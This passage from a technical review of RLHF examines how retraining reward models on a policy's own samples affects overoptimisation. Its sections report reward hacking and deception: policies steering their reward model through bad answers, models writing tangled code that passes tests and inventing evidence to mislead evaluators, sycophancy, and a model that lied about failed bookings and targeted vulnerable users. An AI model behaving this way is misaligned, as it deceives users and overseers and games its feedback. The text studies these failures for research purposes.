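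The next simulation used a small neural network as the reward model and actions with 10 dimensions. Myopic training first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. Widening the network's layers from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated this drift. Training originally used only the latest 50 samples. Enlarging that window to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping all the old data largely eliminated the drift and let myopic training approach the peak, even with the small network.

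Both remedies are simpler than adding a steering term, and developers such as Anthropic and Meta have already used them. Collapse of this kind is therefore most likely when a weak reward model learns only from recent data. (The next section looks at how much reward overoptimisation researchers have measured across rounds of retraining.)

### Correcting overrated responses

The exact steering term needs the inverse of $H$, which is impractical for a large reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore use a simpler correction in their method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO). It replaces the inverse with the identity matrix and considers only how training on a response would change *that response's own* score. If the labeller gives numerical scores and the reward model minimises squared error, the relaxed correction is

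$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(y)-r^*(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. It lowers the score of an overrated response and raises that of an underrated one.

The formula is easier to understand after some rearranging. If $k=\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\rVert^2$, the corrected score is

$$(1-k)\,r_\phi(y)+k\,r^*(y)$$

This mixes the learned reward with the true (oracle) reward. The policy trains on the reward model alone when $k=0$ and on the oracle reward alone when $k=1$. The next table applies $k=0.5$ to the earlier example of D, the answer with invented citations.

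| Response | Oracle reward | Learned score | Corrected score | Policy trained on learned scores | Policy trained on corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 48.5% | 65.8% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| D | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 26.5% | 0.2% |

Removing half the error almost eliminates D, but the correction uses D's true reward, which developers don't know. In the 50-number simulation, $k$ is 1.2 at the target, so the foresighted policy was relying on the true reward and slightly overcorrecting. Its success is therefore hardly surprising. The neural-network simulation also used the true reward.

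For comparisons, the correction depends on the reward model's overconfidence. Suppose the reward model gives a response a 90% chance of beating the reference response, but the labeller would prefer it only 60% of the time, so the error is 0.3. If the gradients of the response's score and of the score gap have an inner product of 0.2, a correction of strength $\gamma=10$ lowers the response's score by $10\times0.3\times0.2=0.6$.

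A "lookahead" version compares the reward model before and after its latest update instead of asking the labeller. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated, so the method lowers the score further. This works only for errors that retraining has started to correct. If neither D nor anything like it appeared in the latest data, D's score doesn't change, so the correction is zero.

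### The test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues compared both versions of FPO with standard training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each of 500 prompts, the policy generated eight short responses. Standard training chose the response the reward model scored highest, while the FPO versions added their correction before choosing. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen response, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that response and a reference response.

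Afterwards, Qwen3.5-9B compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO (with labeller access) against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO (without it) against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
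| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Most of the gain came with extra access to the simulated labeller. Relaxed FPO used the labeller on all eight candidates for each prompt, whereas standard training used it only on the chosen one. With that much access, developers could just pick the candidate that the labeller ranked highest, but the paper doesn't test this baseline.

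The lookahead experiment is a fairer test, but its result is much weaker. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The experiment also used only one random seed. However, lookahead estimated the direction of the reward model's errors well, matching the labeller's verdict on 93% of candidates after the first 40 prompts.

The choice of labeller makes even the large gain hard to interpret. The labeller was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text. The "true" reward therefore measured similarity to the starting model's writing rather than truthfulness. Relaxed FPO may have won because it kept the policy closer to that model. A comparison with the starting model could test this, but the paper doesn't include one. The paper also doesn't track the labeller's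 scores during training, so it isn't clear that standard training collapsed.

The judge's instructions to penalise confident false statements may also have favoured caution. The model from standard training claimed a scientific consensus that nuclear power is less safe than other energy sources, and relaxed FPO corrected this. But when asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the standard model correctly answered that none do, while the relaxed FPO model declined to answer. Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks barely changed.

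The reward model was also unusually limited. Gauthier and colleagues trained only its last layer, which kept the computation manageable and made the loss convex. This is much closer to the theory's assumption of strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Training every layer of a neural network breaks that assumption. In the neural-network simulation, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all 81 points checked.

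Even there, the simplified steering gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the one computed with the inverse matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But without strong convexity, the inverse-matrix formula may not describe what retraining would do, so this agreement doesn't show that either the formula or its simplification predicts the next reward model.

### Can foresight reward manipulation?

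The paper describes foresight in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its introduction calls an optimal foresighted policy "naturally self-correcting" because the policy discounts overrated responses. But after deriving the steering term, the paper says that responses receive a bonus for pushing the reward model to overestimate their own reward. It also describes sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model in this way.

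The optimistic description is right when labellers give accurate numerical scores. If the reward model can shift all its scores by a constant, minimising squared error makes its average score on the policy's responses equal their average oracle reward. Without other constraints on the reward model, the policy's objective $F$ then equals the oracle objective $J$, so the policy can raise its future scores only by giving better responses.

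Comparisons don't provide this protection, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Suppose a weak reward model scores each answer by length alone, as $w$ times its number of paragraphs. Labellers always compare the policy's answer with a reference answer.

| Answer | Paragraphs | Oracle reward | Score after training on full answers | Score after training on stubs |
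|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Full answer | 4 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Stub | 2 | −5 | 4 | 10 |

If the policy gives full answers, the reward model learns that each paragraph is worth 2 points, and a full answer scores 8. If the policy gives stubs, labellers reject nearly all of them, so the reward model learns that each paragraph is worth 5 points, and even a stub scores 10. The KL penalty doesn't offset the stub's higher score if the reference policy gives the two answers equally rarely.

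The steering term pushes the policy towards the stub from the start. When the policy always gives full answers, the stub has a learned score of 4 and a steering term of 4.29, for a total of 8.29, compared with 8 for the full answer. Training with this term would make the policy give bad answers because their rejection raises the policy's scores. A myopically trained policy would keep giving full answers, which have the highest current score under either reward model.

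Relaxed FPO also gives the stub a bonus, although the stub is overrated. The reward model predicts that the stub would win 11.9% of comparisons, when it would win only 0.7%. Correcting that error means increasing the value of a paragraph, which raises the stub's score. At the experiment's strength of $\gamma=10$, the bonus is 2.25, which is too small for the stub to beat the full answer here. Measuring every score relative to the reference answer would remove the incentive in this example, since the full answer would then earn 2 and the stub −5.

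*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) treats an agent's influence over its own reward learning as a hazard. The stub example supports that concern, because the policy does better on its own objective by changing the reward model than by improving its answers. Myopic training removes this incentive by leaving out the steering term, even though the policy's responses still shape the next reward model. Developers would lose this advantage if they adopted the exact steering term, which Gauthier and colleagues have not tried on a language model.

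## Does retraining the reward model on new samples stop reward exploitation?

Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses greatly reduces reward overoptimisation but doesn't stop it. In the main experiment on this question, some exploitation remained after four rounds, even though the labels came from the oracle reward.

### How exploitation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens without retraining the reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated labeller. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its comparisons, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked the labeller's scores for the policy's responses.

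The oracle reward first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gain in oracle reward from reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model (this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty). The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, while the learned reward keeps rising throughout. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.48 when the KL divergence is 55 and returns to zero at a divergence of about 400.

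Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. For this method, the curve is $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The two constants roughly separate two kinds of error. Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ to the loss from random noise in the scores. If the noise varies as much as the true rewards do, a response that scores 2 points above average has a true reward only about 1 point above average. Selecting high scores then still raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the score. They link $\beta$ to responses unlike any in the training data, where a higher score can mean a worse response. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their policies could move further before the oracle reward fell.

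*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the oracle reward.

### What should retraining achieve?

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

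$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta\, d\log k$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. The table uses the same constants as before and a total distance of 20, at which a single round gains almost nothing.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 1.47 | 4.41 |
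| 4 | 5 | 1.39 | 5.56 |

Each extra round of retraining helps less than the one before. Retraining also does not change the losses in $\alpha$, because a new reward model fitted to the same number of labels has just as much random noise.

The assumptions can't hold indefinitely. If they did, developers could gain 1.48 every time they repeated the best single round, even after the policy was giving the best possible responses. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds and left experiments with several rounds to later work.

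### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran those experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the simulated labeller had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered each of 1,000 prompts twice, and the labeller compared the answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

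After the first round, the oracle reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below the starting policy's level. By the fourth round, the oracle reward no longer collapsed for policies that restarted from the SFT model, and the learned and oracle rewards were much closer. Most methods gained little after the third round.

The remaining exploitation was easier to see in the distribution of scores than in their average. The researchers put the learned and oracle rewards on the same scale and compared their distributions. In every round, the two distributions became more alike as the policy moved towards the responses in the latest preference data, then separated again when it moved beyond those responses.

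The researchers also compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. The table shows how many pairs from each round were used to train the final reward model.

| Training data in round 4 | Round 1 pairs | Round 2 pairs | Round 3 pairs | Round 4 pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds pooled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Best |
| Equal sample from each round | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | Slightly better than newest only |
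| Newest round only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Worst of the three, but far better than round 1 |

Pooling helped most at KL divergences between 50 and 200. It was also the best method by the second round.

Developers could instead keep the old reward models and combine them with the new one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, averaging their parameters, and taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or parameters was not clearly better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both performed almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round, but each required running up to four reward models during policy training.

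Old labels are safer to reuse than old reward models, because a correct label stays correct as long as people's preferences don't change, while an old reward model keeps its errors. If an old reward model overrates D, the answer with invented citations, averaging its score with a correct one makes D rare, as in the previous section's example. But the underrated response E would average only 1.5, because the old model scores it at −1 instead of 4. The best policy for the averaged scores gives E about 0.2% of the time instead of about a quarter. Taking the lowest score for each response would make E even rarer.

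### Where should the policy restart?

Restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier exploitation. When the data was sampled equally from each round, their average oracle reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, whereas policies that restarted from the SFT model improved every time.

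As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the last round's initial and final parameters. These policies improved steadily on average and benefited from larger reward models, but the most overoptimised runs still didn't recover.

This appears to conflict with the prediction by Gao and colleagues, which assumes that each round continues from the last. But their formula allows for such a failure if each round goes too far. With the constants above, a round that covers a distance of 25 loses 1.1 points, so four such rounds lose 4.4. Six thousand steps with hardly any KL penalty probably went too far, and a policy that stopped near each round's peak might have continued safely. Continuing also narrowed the range of the policy's responses, which left later rounds less variety to learn from.

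### Does only the newest data matter?

New data clearly helped, and not just by adding more pairs. In round 4, the reward model trained only on the newest pairs prevented the collapse, even though it learned from the same number of pairs as the round 1 model.

But the newest pairs were not always better than older ones. Replacing three-quarters of them with older pairs slightly improved the result, and adding the older pairs without removing any new ones improved it much more. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore seems to come from having four times as many labels. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, regardless of model size. If a similar threshold applied here, it took two pooled rounds of 1,000 pairs each to reach it.

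Another reason to keep old pairs applies when each round restarts the policy from the SFT model. The round 1 pairs came from that model, so they match the policy exactly at the start of every round, while pairs from round 3's policy match it only later, if at all. A reward model trained only on the newest pairs may therefore be least reliable at the start, when the first updates set the policy's direction. Wolf and colleagues compared the three datasets only with restarts from the SFT model, so old pairs might be less useful to a policy that continues from the previous round.

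Other evidence favours pooling old and new data. Meta's reward models for its chat characters kept their accuracy on older batches as new batches were added. In the neural-network simulation of alignment collapse, keeping all the data largely prevented the drift.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted the basic curve to much larger reward models than those in the four-round experiment. The reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the labeller had 70 billion. The paper's law also accounts for the number of labels, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of a policy's responses. Both methods optimise a fixed reward model, so the fit provides little evidence about repeated retraining.

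Policy size may matter less than expected. When Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter policy instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the oracle reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and oracle reward was nearly the same. Wolf and colleagues cite this result to justify their small policy. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws could break down if a policy could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

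Reward model size matters more. Going from 70 to 160 million parameters was enough to change how well some methods worked, so the ranking of the methods could easily change again at 8 billion. The ranking also comes mainly from results at KL divergences above 50. In the PILAF experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, every policy finished with a KL divergence between 12 and 35. Divergences aren't strictly comparable between models, but developers who stop that early may see much smaller differences between the methods.

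The general pattern seems more likely to carry over than the exact numbers. Larger reward models and more labels reduce exploitation, so a well-funded project might see less of it in the first round and gain less from later rounds.

### Can old labels be reweighted instead?

New labels cost money, so some researchers try to adapt the reward model without them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original pairs but give more weight to the ones that the current policy is likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the SFT policy that generated the pairs and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, each pair's loss is multiplied by

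$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

With enough data, the weighted average equals the loss on pairs from the current policy. In the running example, after training with $\beta = 0.5$, a pair comparing A with B gets a weight of 5.9, and one comparing B with C gets 0.11. The weighted loss therefore fits the reward model mainly to comparisons of A with B, which the current policy produces most often.

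Reweighting helps only if the reward model is too limited to fit all the responses at once. A model that could give every response its correct score would learn the same scores under any weighting, given enough labels. Reweighting also can't correct D's score if D never appeared in the data, because there is no pair to weight. If one pair did compare D with A, its weight would be about 1,300 once the policy produced D 26.5% of the time, so a mistaken label on that pair could outweigh hundreds of correct ones. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

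The weights become far more extreme for responses of several hundred tokens, because the ratios for each token multiply. In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which shrinks even a weight of $e^{100}$ to about 1.1, and also capped the largest ones.

The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by the 8-billion-parameter reward model that also labelled the training pairs. The last column shows the method after three stages of reward and policy training.

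| Policy and task | DPO | Standard RLHF | Policy samples, synthetic labels | Reweighted old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | – | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | – | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
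| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The method beat standard RLHF in every comparison, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 on chat. Only the first row averages several seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

But the weights may have contributed little. After each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. In a single-seed comparison, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. The new penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three, so the penalty accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. Strengthening the weights didn't help in another set of runs, where raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 changed the win rate from 74.3% to 72.2%.

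With weights this flat, each stage mostly trains another reward model on the same pairs. That might help by itself, because the new model would make different random errors, and a policy that had learned to exploit the old model's errors would lose its advantage. Comparing the method with an unweighted model retrained in the same way would show how much the weighting adds.

Retraining the reward model less often, after every 100,000 policy samples, gave a higher oracle reward than retraining it after every 25,000 or 50,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because they reset PPO's value function, which estimates the expected reward, each time they switched reward models. Early updates after each reset are unreliable.

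### Can unlabelled samples adapt the reward model?

The fourth column of the table comes from reward learning on policy, a method Lang, Huang and Li proposed in 2024. It retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses without asking people to label them. One version uses the responses only to improve the reward model's internal representation of text. The version in the table gives the responses synthetic preference labels.

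The method did worse than standard RLHF in three of the four comparisons. However, Ackermann and colleagues found no public code, so they wrote their own version from the original paper. Its results on Pythia summaries also had a large standard deviation, 9.7 points across three seeds, so the comparisons are weak evidence against the method. More fundamentally, synthetic labels can correct D only if they come from something that judges D better than the old reward model does.

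*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the latest policy's responses during PPO. In its experiment, the policy learned faster and did better on a separate test set than with a fixed reward model.

### Is accuracy on the policy's own responses enough?

Suppose retraining worked perfectly, and the reward model ranked every pair of the policy's responses correctly. Training could still be extremely slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the reward model scores the policy's likely responses:

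$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate with almost no variance. The table compares two reward models for the starting policy in the running example. Both use the full range from −1 to 1, but the accurate one uses nearly all of it for responses that this policy almost never gives.

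| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A (10% of responses) | 0.02 | 1 |
| Score of B (30%) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Score of C (60%) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.000045 | 0.080 |
| Initial rate of oracle reward gain | 0.00135 | 0.0162 |

The less accurate model wrongly ranks C above B, but it raises the oracle reward 12 times as fast at first, because it separates A clearly from the rest. (The rates assume that policy training adjusts a separate logit for each response and has no KL penalty.)

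A KL penalty makes the problem worse. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy for the accurate model's scores produces A only 10.3% of the time, no matter how long training continues. Developers could fix this by lowering $\beta$, but they would first have to notice that the scores were too close together.

Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10, other things being equal.

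Their experiment also shows what on-policy pairs contribute to a reward model. They trained five reward models for a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the same simulated labeller judged all the pairs.

| On-policy share of training pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
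|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Switching entirely to on-policy pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses by only seven points but doubled the variance of its scores. Part of the benefit may therefore come from more widely spread scores rather than better rankings. When a quarter of the pairs came from other sources, most of the benefit remained, and accuracy on other models' responses was ten points higher.

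Razin and colleagues then trained the policy with each reward model, and with an artificial one that ranked everything correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Training with the artificial model raised the oracle reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with some learned reward models worked better than training on the oracle reward, which had a variance of 0.256. Over longer runs, policies trained on learned rewards levelled off sooner, and their oracle reward sometimes fell.

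Across these reward models, the gain in oracle reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, which was designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. All of these correlations come from only a handful of models.

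A reward model with high variance also needs accurate scores. In a further test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward for every policy, but its inaccuracy kept the oracle reward from rising as much. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because a reward model that clearly separates one policy's responses may give another's nearly equal scores.

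### When the reward model comes from a different lineage

If the best reward model depends on the policy, a general benchmark can't reliably identify it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found signs of this. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder benchmark, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. The researchers also used PPO to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Benchmark scores helped identify the weakest reward models, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

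Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tülu model, did much worse than that. Both families start from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Changing the weight of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Results also suffered, though less severely, when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO.

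Reward variance is one possible explanation, since a reward model built from a different model may not separate the policy's responses as well. Best-of-16 sampling didn't have the same problem. It only chooses among responses that the starting policy already produces, whereas PPO keeps moving the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished reward model directly.

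## What if the labels on the new samples are wrong?

On-policy sampling can correct the reward model's errors about what labellers choose, but not the labellers' own mistakes. Retraining corrects the reward model's score for D, the answer with invented citations, because labellers reject D once they see it. If they liked D, every new batch of pairs would reinforce the reward model's error, and the policy would give D more often.

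### How a small bias grows

Suppose a question has two likely answers. One is correct but cautious, with an oracle reward of 0.3. The other is confident but wrong, with an oracle reward of 0. Labellers can't easily check the facts, so they judge the confident answer as if its reward were 0.5 higher than it is.

Accurate labellers would pick the wrong answer $\sigma(-0.3) = 43\%$ of the time. These labellers pick it $\sigma(0.2) = 55\%$ of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.2 in favour of the wrong answer. It predicts their choices as well as any model could, so a test on held-out labels would not reveal the error.

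The starting policy gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy under the RLHF objective gives that answer.

| β | Accurate labels | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 76% |

The bonus multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and 148 at $\beta = 0.1$. A shift of 12 percentage points in the labels can therefore change the policy's usual answer from right to wrong.

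New pairs from the trained policy get the same biased labels, so the refitted reward model has the same gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a fixed reference policy, the policy keeps giving the wrong answer 76% of the time, no matter how many rounds follow. With methods such as REBEL, which reset the reference policy every round, that rises to 96% after two rounds and 99% after three. After two rounds of resetting, only 8% of new pairs contain both answers, so even labellers who had learned to check the facts would rarely get a chance to correct the policy.

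The same bonus does little harm when the correct answer is truly much better than the wrong one. If it were better by 2 points, labellers would still favour it by 1.5, and training would nearly eliminate the wrong answer.

### When does training make a policy more sycophantic?

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it through the same two steps, reward fitting and policy training. For a prompt that states a false belief, the paper compares responses that agree with the user to responses that correct the user. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels and the KL penalty is strong, training increases agreement when labellers' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing response are positive. In the example above, they are 0.2.

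Even if most labels favour agreement, weak optimisation may not make it more common. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then −0.09, so weak optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer.

Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the average score. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 5% score 2. Training with $\beta = 2$ then reduces agreement, but the stronger optimisation at $\beta = 0.5$ increases it, because it gives much more weight to the few agreeing responses that score 2.

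Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several samples made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment collected no new preference pairs, so it can't separate labellers' bias from the reward models' own errors. But Sharma and colleagues, whom Shapira and colleagues cite, had earlier analysed human preference data and found that people favour responses matching a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

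Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person may share the misconception. If they are right, feedback from a chatbot's own users is especially risky, even when it is on responses from the current model.

### Do people misjudge a trained policy's answers?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

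The preference data for the question task was off-policy. One reward model was trained on earlier human judgements of arguments written by people or GPT-4, and the other was trained on Chatbot Arena users' choices between other models' responses. Training on the programming task used no human labels. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study checked code.

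After training, however, people judged the policies' new answers, much as they would in another round of on-policy labelling. They had three minutes for each question or ten minutes for each program, and they didn't know which model produced the answer.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
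| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

(The last column covers only items that both the original and the trained model got wrong.)

People approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly rose. Most of the judgements in the first row were wrong, so labels like these would be less accurate than coin tosses. Labellers might do better when comparing two responses than when judging one alone, but this study didn't test that.

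The evaluators don't seem to have made these errors through carelessness, since they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The policy had learned to write tangled programs that passed those tests even when they were wrong, and to make up more convincing evidence for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on the true answers instead, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem.

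### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 went wrong in a similar way. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the ratings covered responses from the model in training, so the case isn't clear evidence about on-policy labels. It also published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

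Before release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Their reactions were fresh feedback on the model's own responses. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released it.

### What happens over several rounds?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a training loop that was on-policy throughout. In each round, simulated users rated conversations with the latest version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

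Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging some to act on harmful urges. In one set of runs, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and treated everyone else normally, so an average over all users would hardly have changed. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what such feedback can do but doesn't measure how common it is.

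Labels can also reinforce a bad feature when the labeller doesn't favour it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model so that its better responses often contained the word "AI" and its worse ones usually didn't. They then collected on-policy pairs and had GPT-4.1 label them. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one *without* the word 79% of the time, but DPO and PPO still raised the share of responses containing it from 19% to 100%. The labels correctly identified the better response but didn't show why it was better, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as the quality.

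A survey of human labellers produced the same pattern. The word appeared only in the preferred response in 36% of pairs, and only in the rejected response in 1%.

Hahm and colleagues continued for five rounds, adding new pairs to the old ones each time. The second and third rounds didn't help. By then nearly every new response contained the word, so most new pairs gave no evidence of whether it mattered. The new pairs gradually diluted the misleading ones, and by the fifth round the policy had mostly stopped using the word, but its win rate also rose more slowly. The researchers built the link between the word and quality into their starting model and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

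### Training repeatedly against one AI judge

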